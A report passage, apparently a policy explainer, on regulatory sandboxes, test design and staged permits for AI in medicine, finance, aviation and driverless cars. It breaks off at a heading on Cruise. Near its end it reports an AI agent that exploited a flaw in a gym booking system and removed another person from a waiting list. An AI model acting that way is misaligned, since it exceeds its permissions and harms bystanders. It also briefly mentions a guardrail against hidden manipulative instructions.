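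The FCA can waive some of its rules for a test, whereas the AI Act mostly leaves the rules in force but removes the fines for breaking them. The main exception is Article 59, which lets participants develop certain systems in the public interest, including ones that detect disease, using personal data collected for another purpose.

### Which countries have one

Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open a sandbox. An amendment to the Act, which the European Parliament adopted by 423 votes to 57, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. It also allows the European Commission's AI Office to run a sandbox for the whole EU, with priority for smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

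In August 2025 the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern found that only Spain had a sandbox operating. Five other countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had announced nothing, which leaves one of the 27 EU countries unaccounted for. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament's research service, still used this count in early 2026, so it is unclear how many more had opened by the original deadline. Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and in December 2025 the Spanish authority published compliance guidelines based on the experience.

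The new timetable could leave some companies without help when they need it. A country that waits until the deadline will open its sandbox only four months before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems begin. The German trial took about five months, so even a company that entered on opening day might not finish in time. Makers of medical devices would have a year before their rules begin.

### Germany's rehearsal

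The Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates German networks such as telecoms and electricity, started a seven-month pilot in May 2025 with the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse. Two medical-device companies took part. Their products were at an early stage, and neither company had test data that met the legal requirements, so the pilot included no technical testing.

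The sandbox dealt with legal questions, above all how the AI Act overlaps with the EU's medical-device and data protection rules. This suited the companies in one respect, because they mainly wanted guidance on the rules. The Bundesnetzagentur and its partners also found that access to specialists at other authorities was useful to them in practice. Each company received an exit report with recommendations and a roadmap.

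Other parts of the arrangement worked less well. Companies often expected more than officials could provide and were very concerned about their trade secrets. The organisers also had to design the procedure before the EU had settled the detailed rules for sandboxes, which were still a draft in December 2025. They concluded that an authority should confirm that a company has usable test data before admitting it, agree on confidentiality terms in advance, and require a contact person at the company with enough time and responsibility for the project.

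The organisers also want products that are complete enough to test but that the company can still change. In month 3 the eye-scan company would probably have the same trouble as the two German companies, and by month 18 it would have little left to adjust. One solution the organisers suggest is to admit a company at several stages, for example for legal questions about a prototype and later for a technical check just before launch.

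The organisers think a good candidate for a sandbox has a legal problem that many other companies share and that a lawyer couldn't simply resolve. Officials who have seen one company's technical secrets may later advise its competitor, and the organisers did not work out how to use such knowledge fairly. Their report describes their own project, and it doesn't establish that either product improved or will reach the market sooner.

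### Medical software in the AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, started its AI Airlock in April 2024 with a one-year pilot and four case studies. The second phase attracted 51 applications for seven places, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). About three quarters came from very small or small companies, and 68 percent concerned working prototypes or products in pre-clinical development.

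The seven candidates joined in October 2025 and wrote test plans with MHRA staff. Three then tested their software on data. All seven took part in workshops in February 2026, where regulators, doctors, patient representatives and engineers worked through scenarios. None of the tests affected patients' care. The candidates ran the tests and analysed the results themselves, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*.

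The Airlock examined how to keep software within its intended use, how to plan and monitor later changes, and how to measure the performance of AI in laboratory diagnosis. Tortus, for example, makes software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. If the software starts to influence diagnosis, it may need stricter regulation. It went beyond its intended use in about 39 percent of real-world notes without active guardrails, and in 20 percent with them.

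One of Tortus's guardrails protected the software against users who try to manipulate it with hidden instructions. It worked well in the laboratory but made no significant difference in real use, because the doctors weren't trying to manipulate the software. IDx-DR also had better results in the laboratory than in real use.

Another candidate, the weight-loss company Numan, explored when a wellness product becomes a medical device. Workshop participants found that features could each carry little risk but together make the product look medical. A company that adds and reviews features one at a time could turn its product into a medical device without noticing.

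The MHRA ended the phase with 31 recommendations, including one to give predetermined change control plans a legal basis, which they already have in the United States. It lists no rule changes among the results and doesn't credit the Airlock with bringing any product to market. An outside evaluator, Woodnewton, found that participants valued the open discussions but wanted them to produce clearer guidance. Technical experts thought testing needed 6 to 12 months. The government has funded the Airlock for another three years.

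### Banks in AI Live Testing

The FCA's AI Live Testing is for companies that already have a working trial version of an AI system and want to use it in real markets. Entry is voluntary and competitive, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* (2025). Participants get guidance from the FCA and technical help from its partner Advai. In a call for applications, Ed Towers, who leads the FCA's data science unit, presents the scheme as a way out of "POC paralysis", in which projects get stuck at the proof-of-concept stage (Towers, 2026).

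The first group of firms in the FCA's live AI testing started in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*. The second group started in April 2026 and included Barclays, Experian, Lloyds and UBS. Their projects include supporting investors, detecting money laundering, and using AI agents to make payments. The FCA wants to learn how companies should evaluate such systems, who should be accountable for them, and how to monitor them once customers are using them.

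The scheme has not yet produced an evaluation. The FCA has promised one for the first quarter of 2027 (*AI Live Testing*, 2025) and also planned to publish examples of good and poor practice before the end of 2026. FOW (2026) reported that the agency intends to keep its principles-based approach, so the trials seem more likely to lead to examples than to new rules.

Even the evaluation may not show whether the scheme helps companies launch products, because many participants are large banks that might well have launched the same systems without it. Having plenty of compliance staff would count against these banks if they applied to the FCA's original sandbox.

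### Prescriptions under Utah's waiver

Utah goes further than either British scheme. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can let a company use AI despite a state law that would otherwise prevent it. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended in 2026, the company must have the necessary expertise and money, have a plan to control the risks, and keep the trial suitably limited. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice. The office must audit the company and may end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The state accepts no liability for harm.

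Since January 2026, Doctronic has used AI in Utah to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company as long as Doctronic keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The AI can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled drugs.

The agreement loosens doctors' oversight in three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, doctors review renewals soon after the AI issues them, though Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they would check only 10 percent. In the third, they review a random sample.

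Fierce Healthcare also reported results from the first five months. The table converts the percentages to 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Doctors' assessment | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor would have renewed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor would have renewed on the information collected | 22 |
| Send to a doctor | Appropriate | 193 |
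| Send to a doctor | Too cautious | 87 |

Doctors agreed with 91 percent of the AI's decisions to renew, or 97 percent after a second opinion. But the second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so the extra check could only raise the agreement rate. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and the number of cases was small. The state has started an independent review.

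Those 22 renewals matter more in the later phases, when most would go out before any doctor saw them. They weren't necessarily dangerous, since Doctronic rated no disagreement above "minor-to-moderate risk" in its first two monthly reports, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. After about three months, the office had heard of no serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefits either.

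Another Utah participant, Legion Health, faces a stricter test. Its terms require that doctors and the AI agree more than 98 percent of the time at one stage and more than 99 percent at a later one, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. Doctronic's 91 percent would be well below both thresholds if the two companies measure agreement the same way.

The scheme has kept growing. In October 2026 the office signed agreements with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The new trials include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth.

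| Scheme | What participants get | Findings so far | Effect on products and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Airlock | Advice, joint test plans and workshops | Reports on 11 case studies over two phases | Recommendations to regulators and companies |
| AI Live Testing | Advice and technical help | Evaluation due in early 2027 | Examples of good and poor practice planned |
| Utah | Temporary relief from state rules | Early company data and state updates | Doctronic serves patients under a temporary waiver |

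Utah's trials are also meant to help lawmakers write permanent rules. The Utah Office of AI Policy was already drafting legislation in 2024, before Doctronic had renewed any prescriptions, but it based that work on a survey, panels and focus groups, according to its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024).

### Who checks the tests

A regulator may not have the technical staff to judge an AI trial. Woodnewton's evaluation of the Airlock called for more AI expertise within the programme, and the Bundesnetzagentur considers such expertise essential. Marcelin warns that some EU countries may give their sandboxes more resources than others.

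Regulators usually rely on outside experts. The FCA uses Advai, and Utah has a network of doctors and researchers who review proposals and suggest safeguards. The network's members include staff of Intermountain Health and the University of Utah, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*. Intermountain and the university's health system are now running trials, so some members would have to stay out of decisions about their own employers.

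A regulator that borrows experts still needs some knowledge of its own. Someone at the agency has to notice, for example, that checking only the disagreements will push up the agreement rate. Financial sandboxes needed skilled staff too, but checking a refund guarantee or a company's capital was closer to the FCA's normal work. The shortage of skilled staff is therefore a bigger problem for AI sandboxes.

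### One product, several authorities

Doctronic worked closely with Utah's AI office before launch, and the office had several medical professionals review the plan. But the state's medical board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for its immediate suspension, arguing that every refill requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and other drugs.

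The state refused, because doctors were still approving every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) reminded the board that its role was advisory but invited it to review the data and future proposals. Doctronic had engaged early with the AI office but still took the board by surprise. The office later set up a joint working group with the board.

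Federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), though the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene. The FDA could change its mind more easily than it could withdraw a written waiver. It is also unclear who would pay if a patient were harmed. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, told Marketplace that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind the AI is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor would be.

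Sandboxes can reduce these conflicts by involving the other authorities from the start. The Airlock's expert committee includes the data protection regulator, the health service and the bodies that assess devices. The EU's protection from fines gives companies a reason to want other authorities involved, because it covers other laws only if the relevant authorities take part. However, more people then have to agree on each test plan.

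Financial companies had a milder version of this problem. The FCA couldn't make a bank open an account for a start-up, but it controlled many of the rules that hindered testing. Medical AI more often falls under several laws, and each may have its own regulator.

### Guidance without relief

A company may doubt that spending months in a sandbox is worthwhile if every rule still applies. The Airlock's 51 applications suggest that many companies want advice even without a waiver, but applying takes much less effort than taking part. Finding out whether the advice improved a product would require comparing participants with rejected applicants.

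Regulatory relief matters more when a company couldn't legally test its product without it. Utah's waiver allowed Doctronic to run its trial, and restricted authorisation similarly allows British financial start-ups to run theirs. The eye-scan company can run a clinical study without a waiver, so a sandbox would mainly give it information and perhaps a faster assessment. Ordinary pre-submission advice might provide the same benefit with less paperwork.

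This doubt applies equally to finance and AI, though advice about an AI system may go out of date sooner.

### Results that stop at the border

Utah's waiver does not apply in Arizona, so Doctronic has begun separate talks with regulators there. In the EU, the AI Act applies in every member state, which should make one country's legal guidance useful in another. But Marcelin warns that companies might choose the least demanding sandbox. The Commission's draft rules are intended to make sandboxes more consistent, and the planned EU-level sandbox could also help.

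In finance, too, permission is a national or state matter. AI adds the difficulty that test results may not hold for different people or equipment. DeepX Health, which makes software that checks skin lesions for cancer, used the Airlock to ask whether foreign data could help it monitor the software's performance on skin tones for which British data are scarce. Such data could reveal errors that would not show up in a small British sample, though the cameras and patients might also differ from those in Britain. Even within one country, two laboratories may prepare and scan the same kind of tissue differently, and software that detects cancer reliably in one may do worse in the other.

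## Shared test data and agreed lists of uses

A test result means little to a regulator that doesn't know which cases the test included. A company and its regulator can settle this before the test by sharing data or agreeing on how to test. They can also limit the first approval to the uses the test covers.

### What the two sides can share

Development data are the examples a company builds its system from. A health service might give the eye-scan company 50,000 retinal photographs with specialists' diagnoses, which would help a start-up that has no hospital partner. Synthetic data are artificial examples that resemble real ones without describing real people. They help where privacy law prevents sharing or where real cases are rare. But they contain only problems that their makers thought of or that were in the original data, so good results on synthetic pictures are weak evidence that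 the system will work on real patients.

The two sides can also agree on a test protocol, which defines the patients, the number of cases, the pass mark and what counts as a failure. IDx settled much of this with the FDA's input before its trial. A protocol can be public, because knowing that software must detect 85 percent of cases doesn't help anyone fake the result.

A held-out test set has to stay secret. If the eye-scan company had the test photographs and their diagnoses, it could store the answers and score 100 percent with software that cannot recognise disease. Engineers can also spoil a test unintentionally by trying many versions on the same cases until one passes by luck. If 20 versions each had a 5 percent chance of passing a test they should fail, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64 percent. The chance is lower in practice because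 versions of one system tend to fail on the same cases. But engineers who find out which cases those are can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) warns that developers must carefully control any testing of several models on one test set. The report comes from a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss start-up Daedalean. Whoever holds the test set can allow each version one attempt, report only a pass or a fail, and replace the cases regularly, but then a company that fails doesn't learn why. The holder could release old cases as development data after each round, but it would then have to pay for new ones.

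The regulator or an independent laboratory can hold the test data. Article 58 of the EU's AI Act requires sandboxes to help develop shared tools for testing AI systems. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) separates a development environment, where a company builds the legal requirements into its design, from an assessment environment for tests shortly before launch. Outside experts could run those tests without issuing binding certificates. Separating the environments would also make it easier to hide the test cases from the company's engineers.

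### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the regulator wants fewer than 1 in 1,000 people screened to have sight-threatening disease that the software passes as healthy. The company tests *n* people and finds no such failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the results are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

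*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The company therefore needs about 3,000 clean trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. With 300 clean trials, it could rule out only rates above 1 in 100.

A rule that allows no failures can easily reject good products. The table shows how many people the company would have to test if the protocol allowed a few failures, and how often software better than the limit would pass.

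| Failures allowed | People needed (approx.) | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% | 99% |

Software that fails half as often as the limit allows would still fail the smallest test 78 percent of the time. A company with such software should ask, before the test starts, for a larger test that allows a few failures. If it could add people after seeing a failure, it could keep adding them until chance brought the measured failure rate under the limit.

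The protocol must also define the miss rate as a share of either everyone screened or only those with sight-threatening disease. If 2 percent of the people screened have the disease, a test of 3,000 people includes only about 60 of them. If the software catches all of these cases, the test shows that it misses fewer than about 5 percent of people with the disease. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, the company would need 3,000 people with the disease, which means screening about 150,000.

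### When a clean run misleads

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the company takes ten photographs of each of 300 people, and the software tends to fail on all of a person's pictures or none, it has closer to 300 trials than 3,000. The problem is worse with video, because 3,000 frames at ten frames a second last only five minutes and might show a single aircraft against the same sky. As Cima and colleagues explain, errors in neighbouring frames may occur together when a system operates in conditions that its training data barely covered.

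The formula is also valid only if the test cases resemble those the product will handle. Suppose a tenth of customers are photographed with an old camera, and the software fails on 1 in 50 of them. Those failures alone make the overall rate 1 in 500, twice the limit. A test that left out that camera could find no failures, however many people it included. If a tenth of the 3,000 people were photographed with the old camera, the company would expect six failures among those 300 and would almost certainly see at least one. But to show that the rate for the old camera is below 1 in 1,000, the company would need 3,000 people photographed with it. Cima and colleagues make the same point about flying conditions, where a good average can hide poor performance in part of the operating range.

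A test without errors is evidence only about the version tested, so every retrained version needs its own test. A company can keep the system from changing between tests. Daedalean freezes its neural networks after training and tests each update before it is installed during ground maintenance, according to *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA. Even an unchanged system can become less reliable if its surroundings change, for example when pharmacies buy a new camera.

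### Drawing up a list of uses

Since evidence about hospitals may not apply to pharmacies, the two sides can agree which uses the company may offer and in what order. They start by listing everything customers might want to do with the system, then rate each use by how much harm a mistake could cause and how uncertain they are about the system's performance. They exclude some uses, decide what evidence the others need, and agree what result allows the company to add the next use. EASA (2026) suggests that aviation authorities ask similar questions early, including what the system should not be used for.

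The eye-scan company's list might look like this, with harm and uncertainty each rated from 1 to 5:

| Use | Harm × uncertainty | Evidence needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put urgent hospital photographs first, with a doctor still reading them all | 1 × 2 = 2 | Test on 1,000 stored photographs | Allowed at launch |
| Decide which clinic patients should see a specialist | 3 × 2 = 6 | Trial with clinic staff | Added if the trial meets its pass mark |
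| Do the same in pharmacies | 3 × 4 = 12 | Trial with pharmacy staff and all customers' camera models | Added after clean results from clinics and a successful pharmacy trial |
| Tell patients with known disease that treatment can wait | 5 × 5 = 25 | None agreed | Excluded |

The clinic results would count only if specialists re-examined people whom the software passed as healthy. Otherwise, the results would show no missed cases, however many patients the software screened.

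Tests can reduce the uncertainty of a use but not its harm. A successful pharmacy trial might cut the uncertainty from 4 to 2, which would bring that use down to the same score as clinic screening. To reduce the harm, the company would have to change how people use the software, for example by having a doctor check a sample of the results every day. Multiplying the ratings can mislead, because a use with a harm of 5 and an uncertainty of 1 would score only 5, less than clinic screening. The two sides might therefore exclude every use with a harm of 5, whatever its total. The ratings are judgements, and a company that wants to sell to pharmacies has a reason to argue for low ratings.

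In the United States, a company with a list like this would still need clearance for each new use, but it would know what evidence to collect. Utah's agreement with Doctronic comes closer to a binding list because it limits which drugs the AI may renew prescriptions for.

EASA has introduced its AI guidance in a similar order, beginning in 2021 with systems that assist people. In 2024 it added systems that make decisions or take actions under human oversight. In June 2026 it proposed extending the guidance to advanced automation, in which people may have little or no chance to intervene.

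### Starting in a park in Japan

A driverless-vehicle start-up founded in 2016 negotiated a similar sequence with Japan's transport ministry. The ministry cut some of the paperwork and let the company start with the simplest scenarios, but closely examined the technical specifications and safety plans for those scenarios. The company first ran its vehicle in a park in Fukuoka under the ministry's supervision. The ministry used data from that trial for a basic safety check, then let the company continue in a historic park in Nara without repeating the initial certification. The process took more than 12 months.

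The same company had already been through a stricter process in a European city. It spent three months on technical requirements and four more on over 40 scenarios, including a backup plan for rainy days, although the city is dry. Officials refused to negotiate, and the company received a one-month permit. In the United States, its test data and safety plans from California gave it no advantage when it applied in Indiana.

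Japan's approach took longer than the European one but gave the company an approval it could build on. The company says its record in China and Europe also helped persuade the Japanese authorities, so some of the difference may come from experience rather than from the list of scenarios. The company reported how long it took to get permission in each place, but not accident rates. Larger permit schemes widen the limits on where a driverless car may run, known as its operational design domain, step by step.

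### Daedalean and the aviation regulator

EASA and Daedalean worked out how to test neural networks before there was an application to decide. Their first project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and studied a system that guides aircraft in to land. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and studied cameras that spot other aircraft.

Their main result was a method called the W-shaped process. Engineers traditionally develop aircraft software in a V, working down from requirements to code and back up through tests that check the code against the requirements. The W adds machine learning steps in the middle. Engineers assemble the training and test data, choose how to measure success, train the model and evaluate it on the test data. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its performance. A separate check confirms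 that they used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.

EASA (2021) said it had used findings from both projects in its first machine-learning guidance, which it opened for public comment in April 2021. It did not publish its first proposal for binding rules until November 2025, and it had not yet responded to the comments by September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

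This influence did not assure Daedalean of approval for its own products. The joint report states that it isn't binding advice and creates no expectation of future approval. By October 2025, more than six years after the first project began, the company's aircraft-detection system had passed two of its four certification audits. AOPA reported that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. In January 2026 the drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs, according to ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026). The price may partly reflect Daedalean's knowledge of certification, but Destinus was also buying the company's navigation and perception technology.

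The arrangement also shows how one company can influence the tests its competitors will face. Both projects used Daedalean's products as examples, and the company owns the copyright in the joint report. Its chief executive told AOPA that he expected other developers to seek its help with certification. A method built around cameras and fixed networks might not suit a competitor whose system works differently.

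There were some checks on this influence. EASA consulted the public on its guidance, and Cima and colleagues report that a separate working group reached compatible conclusions. Most of the W-shaped process would apply to any network trained on labelled examples, including the eye-scan company's.

Confidentiality limited what other companies could learn. The public report leaves out sections on how the software tracks aircraft over time and how the neural network fits into the complete system. Competitors can read how to test a network in general, but they can't see all of the reasoning for why Daedalean's system would be safe enough to fly. An appendix on the graphics chips that run neural networks wasn't available to readers until January 2024, according to EASA's web page for the report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024).

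### Singapore's outside testers

Singapore has involved many more companies, but its scheme doesn't lead to regulatory approval. In February 2025 the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, started a pilot that paired 17 companies using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application tested had to be in use or intended for use, and the tester couldn't be the organisation that built or deployed it.

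AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that none of the participants had the right test data ready. They rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications open to the public. Most built test sets for their particular use, and many added deliberate attacks or simulated unusual cases. Even deciding what to test was difficult. In a later round, a Thai bank's technology company had its internal chatbot tested in Thai, in English, in a mixture of the two, and in Thai written with the Roman alphabet, most of which a standard English test would have missed.

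The two most common ways to mark the answers were human review and a second language model acting as judge. The AI Verify Foundation considers such judges necessary for large tests but warns that people have to check them. A judge's errors weaken the calculation above. If it detects only half of the failures, 3,000 apparently clean answers rule out only failure rates above 1 in 500.

The pilot became a permanent scheme in July 2025. Each test lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. The AI Verify Foundation (2026) reported that the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. The scheme has also contributed to voluntary testing guidelines that are useful to other companies. But we can't tell from case studies whether the tested applications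 later failed less often than untested ones.

The scheme is partly meant to introduce testers to potential customers, and a tester that hopes for more work from a company has a reason to be lenient. Singapore has responded by accrediting testers after checking their competence, track record and finances. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the first five were announced in October 2026. Four of them had tested applications in the scheme's latest round. That experience is a good qualification, but newer testing firms may find that the established ones have already shaped what counts as good practice.

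Large technology companies have also had a say. Google was the only company to work with Singapore's agencies on a separate trial of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026). The government also consulted more than 20 companies on its test kit for agents, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the telecoms company Singtel. Consulting that many makes the tests less likely to suit only one company's product.

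### When a product outgrows its list

The value of a list of uses depends on how well the regulator can notice when a product has moved beyond it. *Evaluating an AI Act Regulatory Sandbox Framework Against Pilot Cases*, by van de Hoef, Smit and colleagues, uses 46 pilot cases to evaluate a sandbox design. Early results suggest that products can move beyond such a list before launch. Companies had trouble defining what their system was for, and new capabilities changed some systems' design and purpose while they were still in the sandbox. The researchers also found that authorities could see too little of what happened after a system reached the market.

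A company can build some limits into its product. The eye-scan software could reject pictures from cameras that aren't on the list, and the company could send the regulator a monthly count of scans by type of site. If pharmacies suddenly accounted for a fifth of the scans before the pharmacy trial had finished, the regulator would know that customers had gone beyond the agreement. This is harder with a chatbot, because a doctor can ask it for a summary and then, in the next sentence, for a diagnosis.

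An AI agent may carry out a task on the agreed list in a way the list doesn't cover. Chee describes an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. Booking a class would be acceptable under almost any ranking of uses by harm, and a test that checked only whether the user got a place would have counted this as a success. Singapore's test kit therefore also checks which tools an agent used, what information it read, and whether it stayed within its permissions. An agreed list for an agent would need to cover these actions as well as its tasks.

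## Staged permits for driverless cars

A staged permit makes an agreed list of uses legally binding. A driverless-car company must gather evidence within its current operational design domain, which covers roads, speeds, weather and hours, before the regulator allows the next step. California has issued such permits to several companies, of which one has lost them and one has barely used them.

### From a test driver to paying passengers

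California adopted its first rules for driverless testing and public use in 2018, according to CalChamber's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers in it. The DMV announced a full revision of its rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The commission's requirements did not change, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

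| Step | Agency | What the company may do | Main condition for an ordinary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Test with a trained person in the driver's seat | Qualified and trained test drivers |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | Test with nobody in the driver's seat | 50,000 test miles with a driver |
| Deployment | DMV | Operate outside a test programme | 50,000 more test miles without a driver |
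| Paid driverless rides | Commission | Charge passengers | DMV deployment permit, insurance and an approved passenger safety plan |

For the first stage, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the person behind the wheel to be able to take over immediately and to have had no drunk-driving conviction for ten years. Members of the public may ride in a test car if they don't pay. Cars that can't exceed 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles of testing at each stage, while heavy trucks need 500,000, of which up to 400,000 can come from other states.

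To earn a permit, the company must not only log enough miles but also describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The DMV can ask outside experts to help review it. The company must also certify that it has tested the cars and is satisfied that they are safe, as the 2018 rules already required. This is a form of self-certification, but the DMV can refuse a permit if it disagrees.

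The California Public Utilities Commission oversees passenger safety and leaves the DMV to judge how well the car drives. According to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the passenger safety plan must explain how people will find the right car, reach the company during a ride and get help if someone threatens them. The commission has separate rules for free pilot rides and for paid rides with a safety driver.

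### Widening the permitted conditions

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that applies for deployment to state where and when its cars will drive themselves, and to certify that they cannot do so anywhere else. The company must also explain how its cars recognise conditions they can't handle, such as heavy rain, and how they then come to a safe stop.

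The company needs new approval to add an area, a type of road or a vehicle model, to change the operating hours, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Under the 2026 rules it must first complete another 25,000 test miles and update its safety case. New driving software is not on this list, so a company that keeps to the same roads and hours can apparently replace the software it used to get its permit without applying again, although it must report crashes and failures afterwards. Medical-device rules are stricter on this point, because a significant change needs either a new submission or an approved change control plan.

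The company must tell local authorities which roads it will use, but they can't veto the plan. When Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, asked to expand in January 2026, San Diego's public transport agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trams, citing a power cut in San Francisco the month before. The California Public Utilities Commission ruled that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that local control was a policy question for another proceeding. The commission's staff did ask Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions.

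### What 50,000 miles can show

California will be the only state to make a permit depend on a fixed number of test miles, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). By the 3/*n* formula for trials with no failures, 50,000 miles without a particular kind of failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 17,000 miles, which would be enough to catch a car that regularly runs red lights.

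Driving the 50,000-mile minimum shows almost nothing about how often a company's cars kill people. Slightly more than one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show that its cars kill people less often than once in 100 million miles, a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death, which is 6,000 times the minimum. Sidley quotes research that reached a similar conclusion.

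The minimum is more useful for making companies collect data under the conditions they plan to operate in. The miles must cover the whole intended domain, so a company that wants to drive at night in San Francisco can't drive them all in the suburbs on sunny afternoons. The DMV can also compare crash reports, hard-braking events and system failures from those miles with the safety case. A company could still complete 50,000 miles without encountering the rare situations that matter most.

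### Reports, restrictions and suspensions

After deployment, the company sends the DMV quarterly reports on miles driven, system failures and cars that got stuck. Crash reports are due sooner, under federal deadlines. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer considered the driving dangerous.

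These reports are useful because the DMV can respond to them without closing the whole service. It can reduce the fleet, remove an area or type of road, shorten the hours, or require a person in the car. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could be finished. The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have the restriction lifted, the company must show that it has fixed the problem.

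The DMV can also suspend a permit immediately if a company has misrepresented safety information, or if its cars have an open federal recall of the driving system. The recall power could discourage companies from reporting defects promptly, because a report gives the DMV grounds to take the affected cars off the road, so the DMV would have to use it sparingly.

### Waymo's slow route

Waymo logged more than 13 million test miles and won seven regulatory approvals in California between 2014 and 2023, according to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). The last approval allowed it to charge for driverless rides. Waymo's test mileage was more than 130 times the total now required to deploy an ordinary car, so the mileage minimum would not have held it back.

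Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, nearly three years earlier. Arizona requires much less from companies before they launch. Comparing one company in two states is better than comparing two companies in one state. But San Francisco's hills and crowded streets are also harder to drive than suburban Phoenix, so the permits explain only part of the delay, and perhaps not most of it.

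Approvals of staged permits should speed up as the regulator gets to know a company, and the dates in the commission's record show that they did at first.

| What Waymo asked the commission to approve | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
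| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

A good record may earn a company quicker decisions, but the regulator has more to ask about as the company grows. Waymo's second and third requests only needed staff to check a revised safety plan, which is simpler than reviewing a first application. The fourth used the same short procedure but took almost as long as the first, because it covered a new vehicle and a much larger area, and the commission's staff wanted to know more about how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars. According to CBS News, Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County when the DMV approved the larger area in November 2025.

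### Cruise's fast rise and sudden stop

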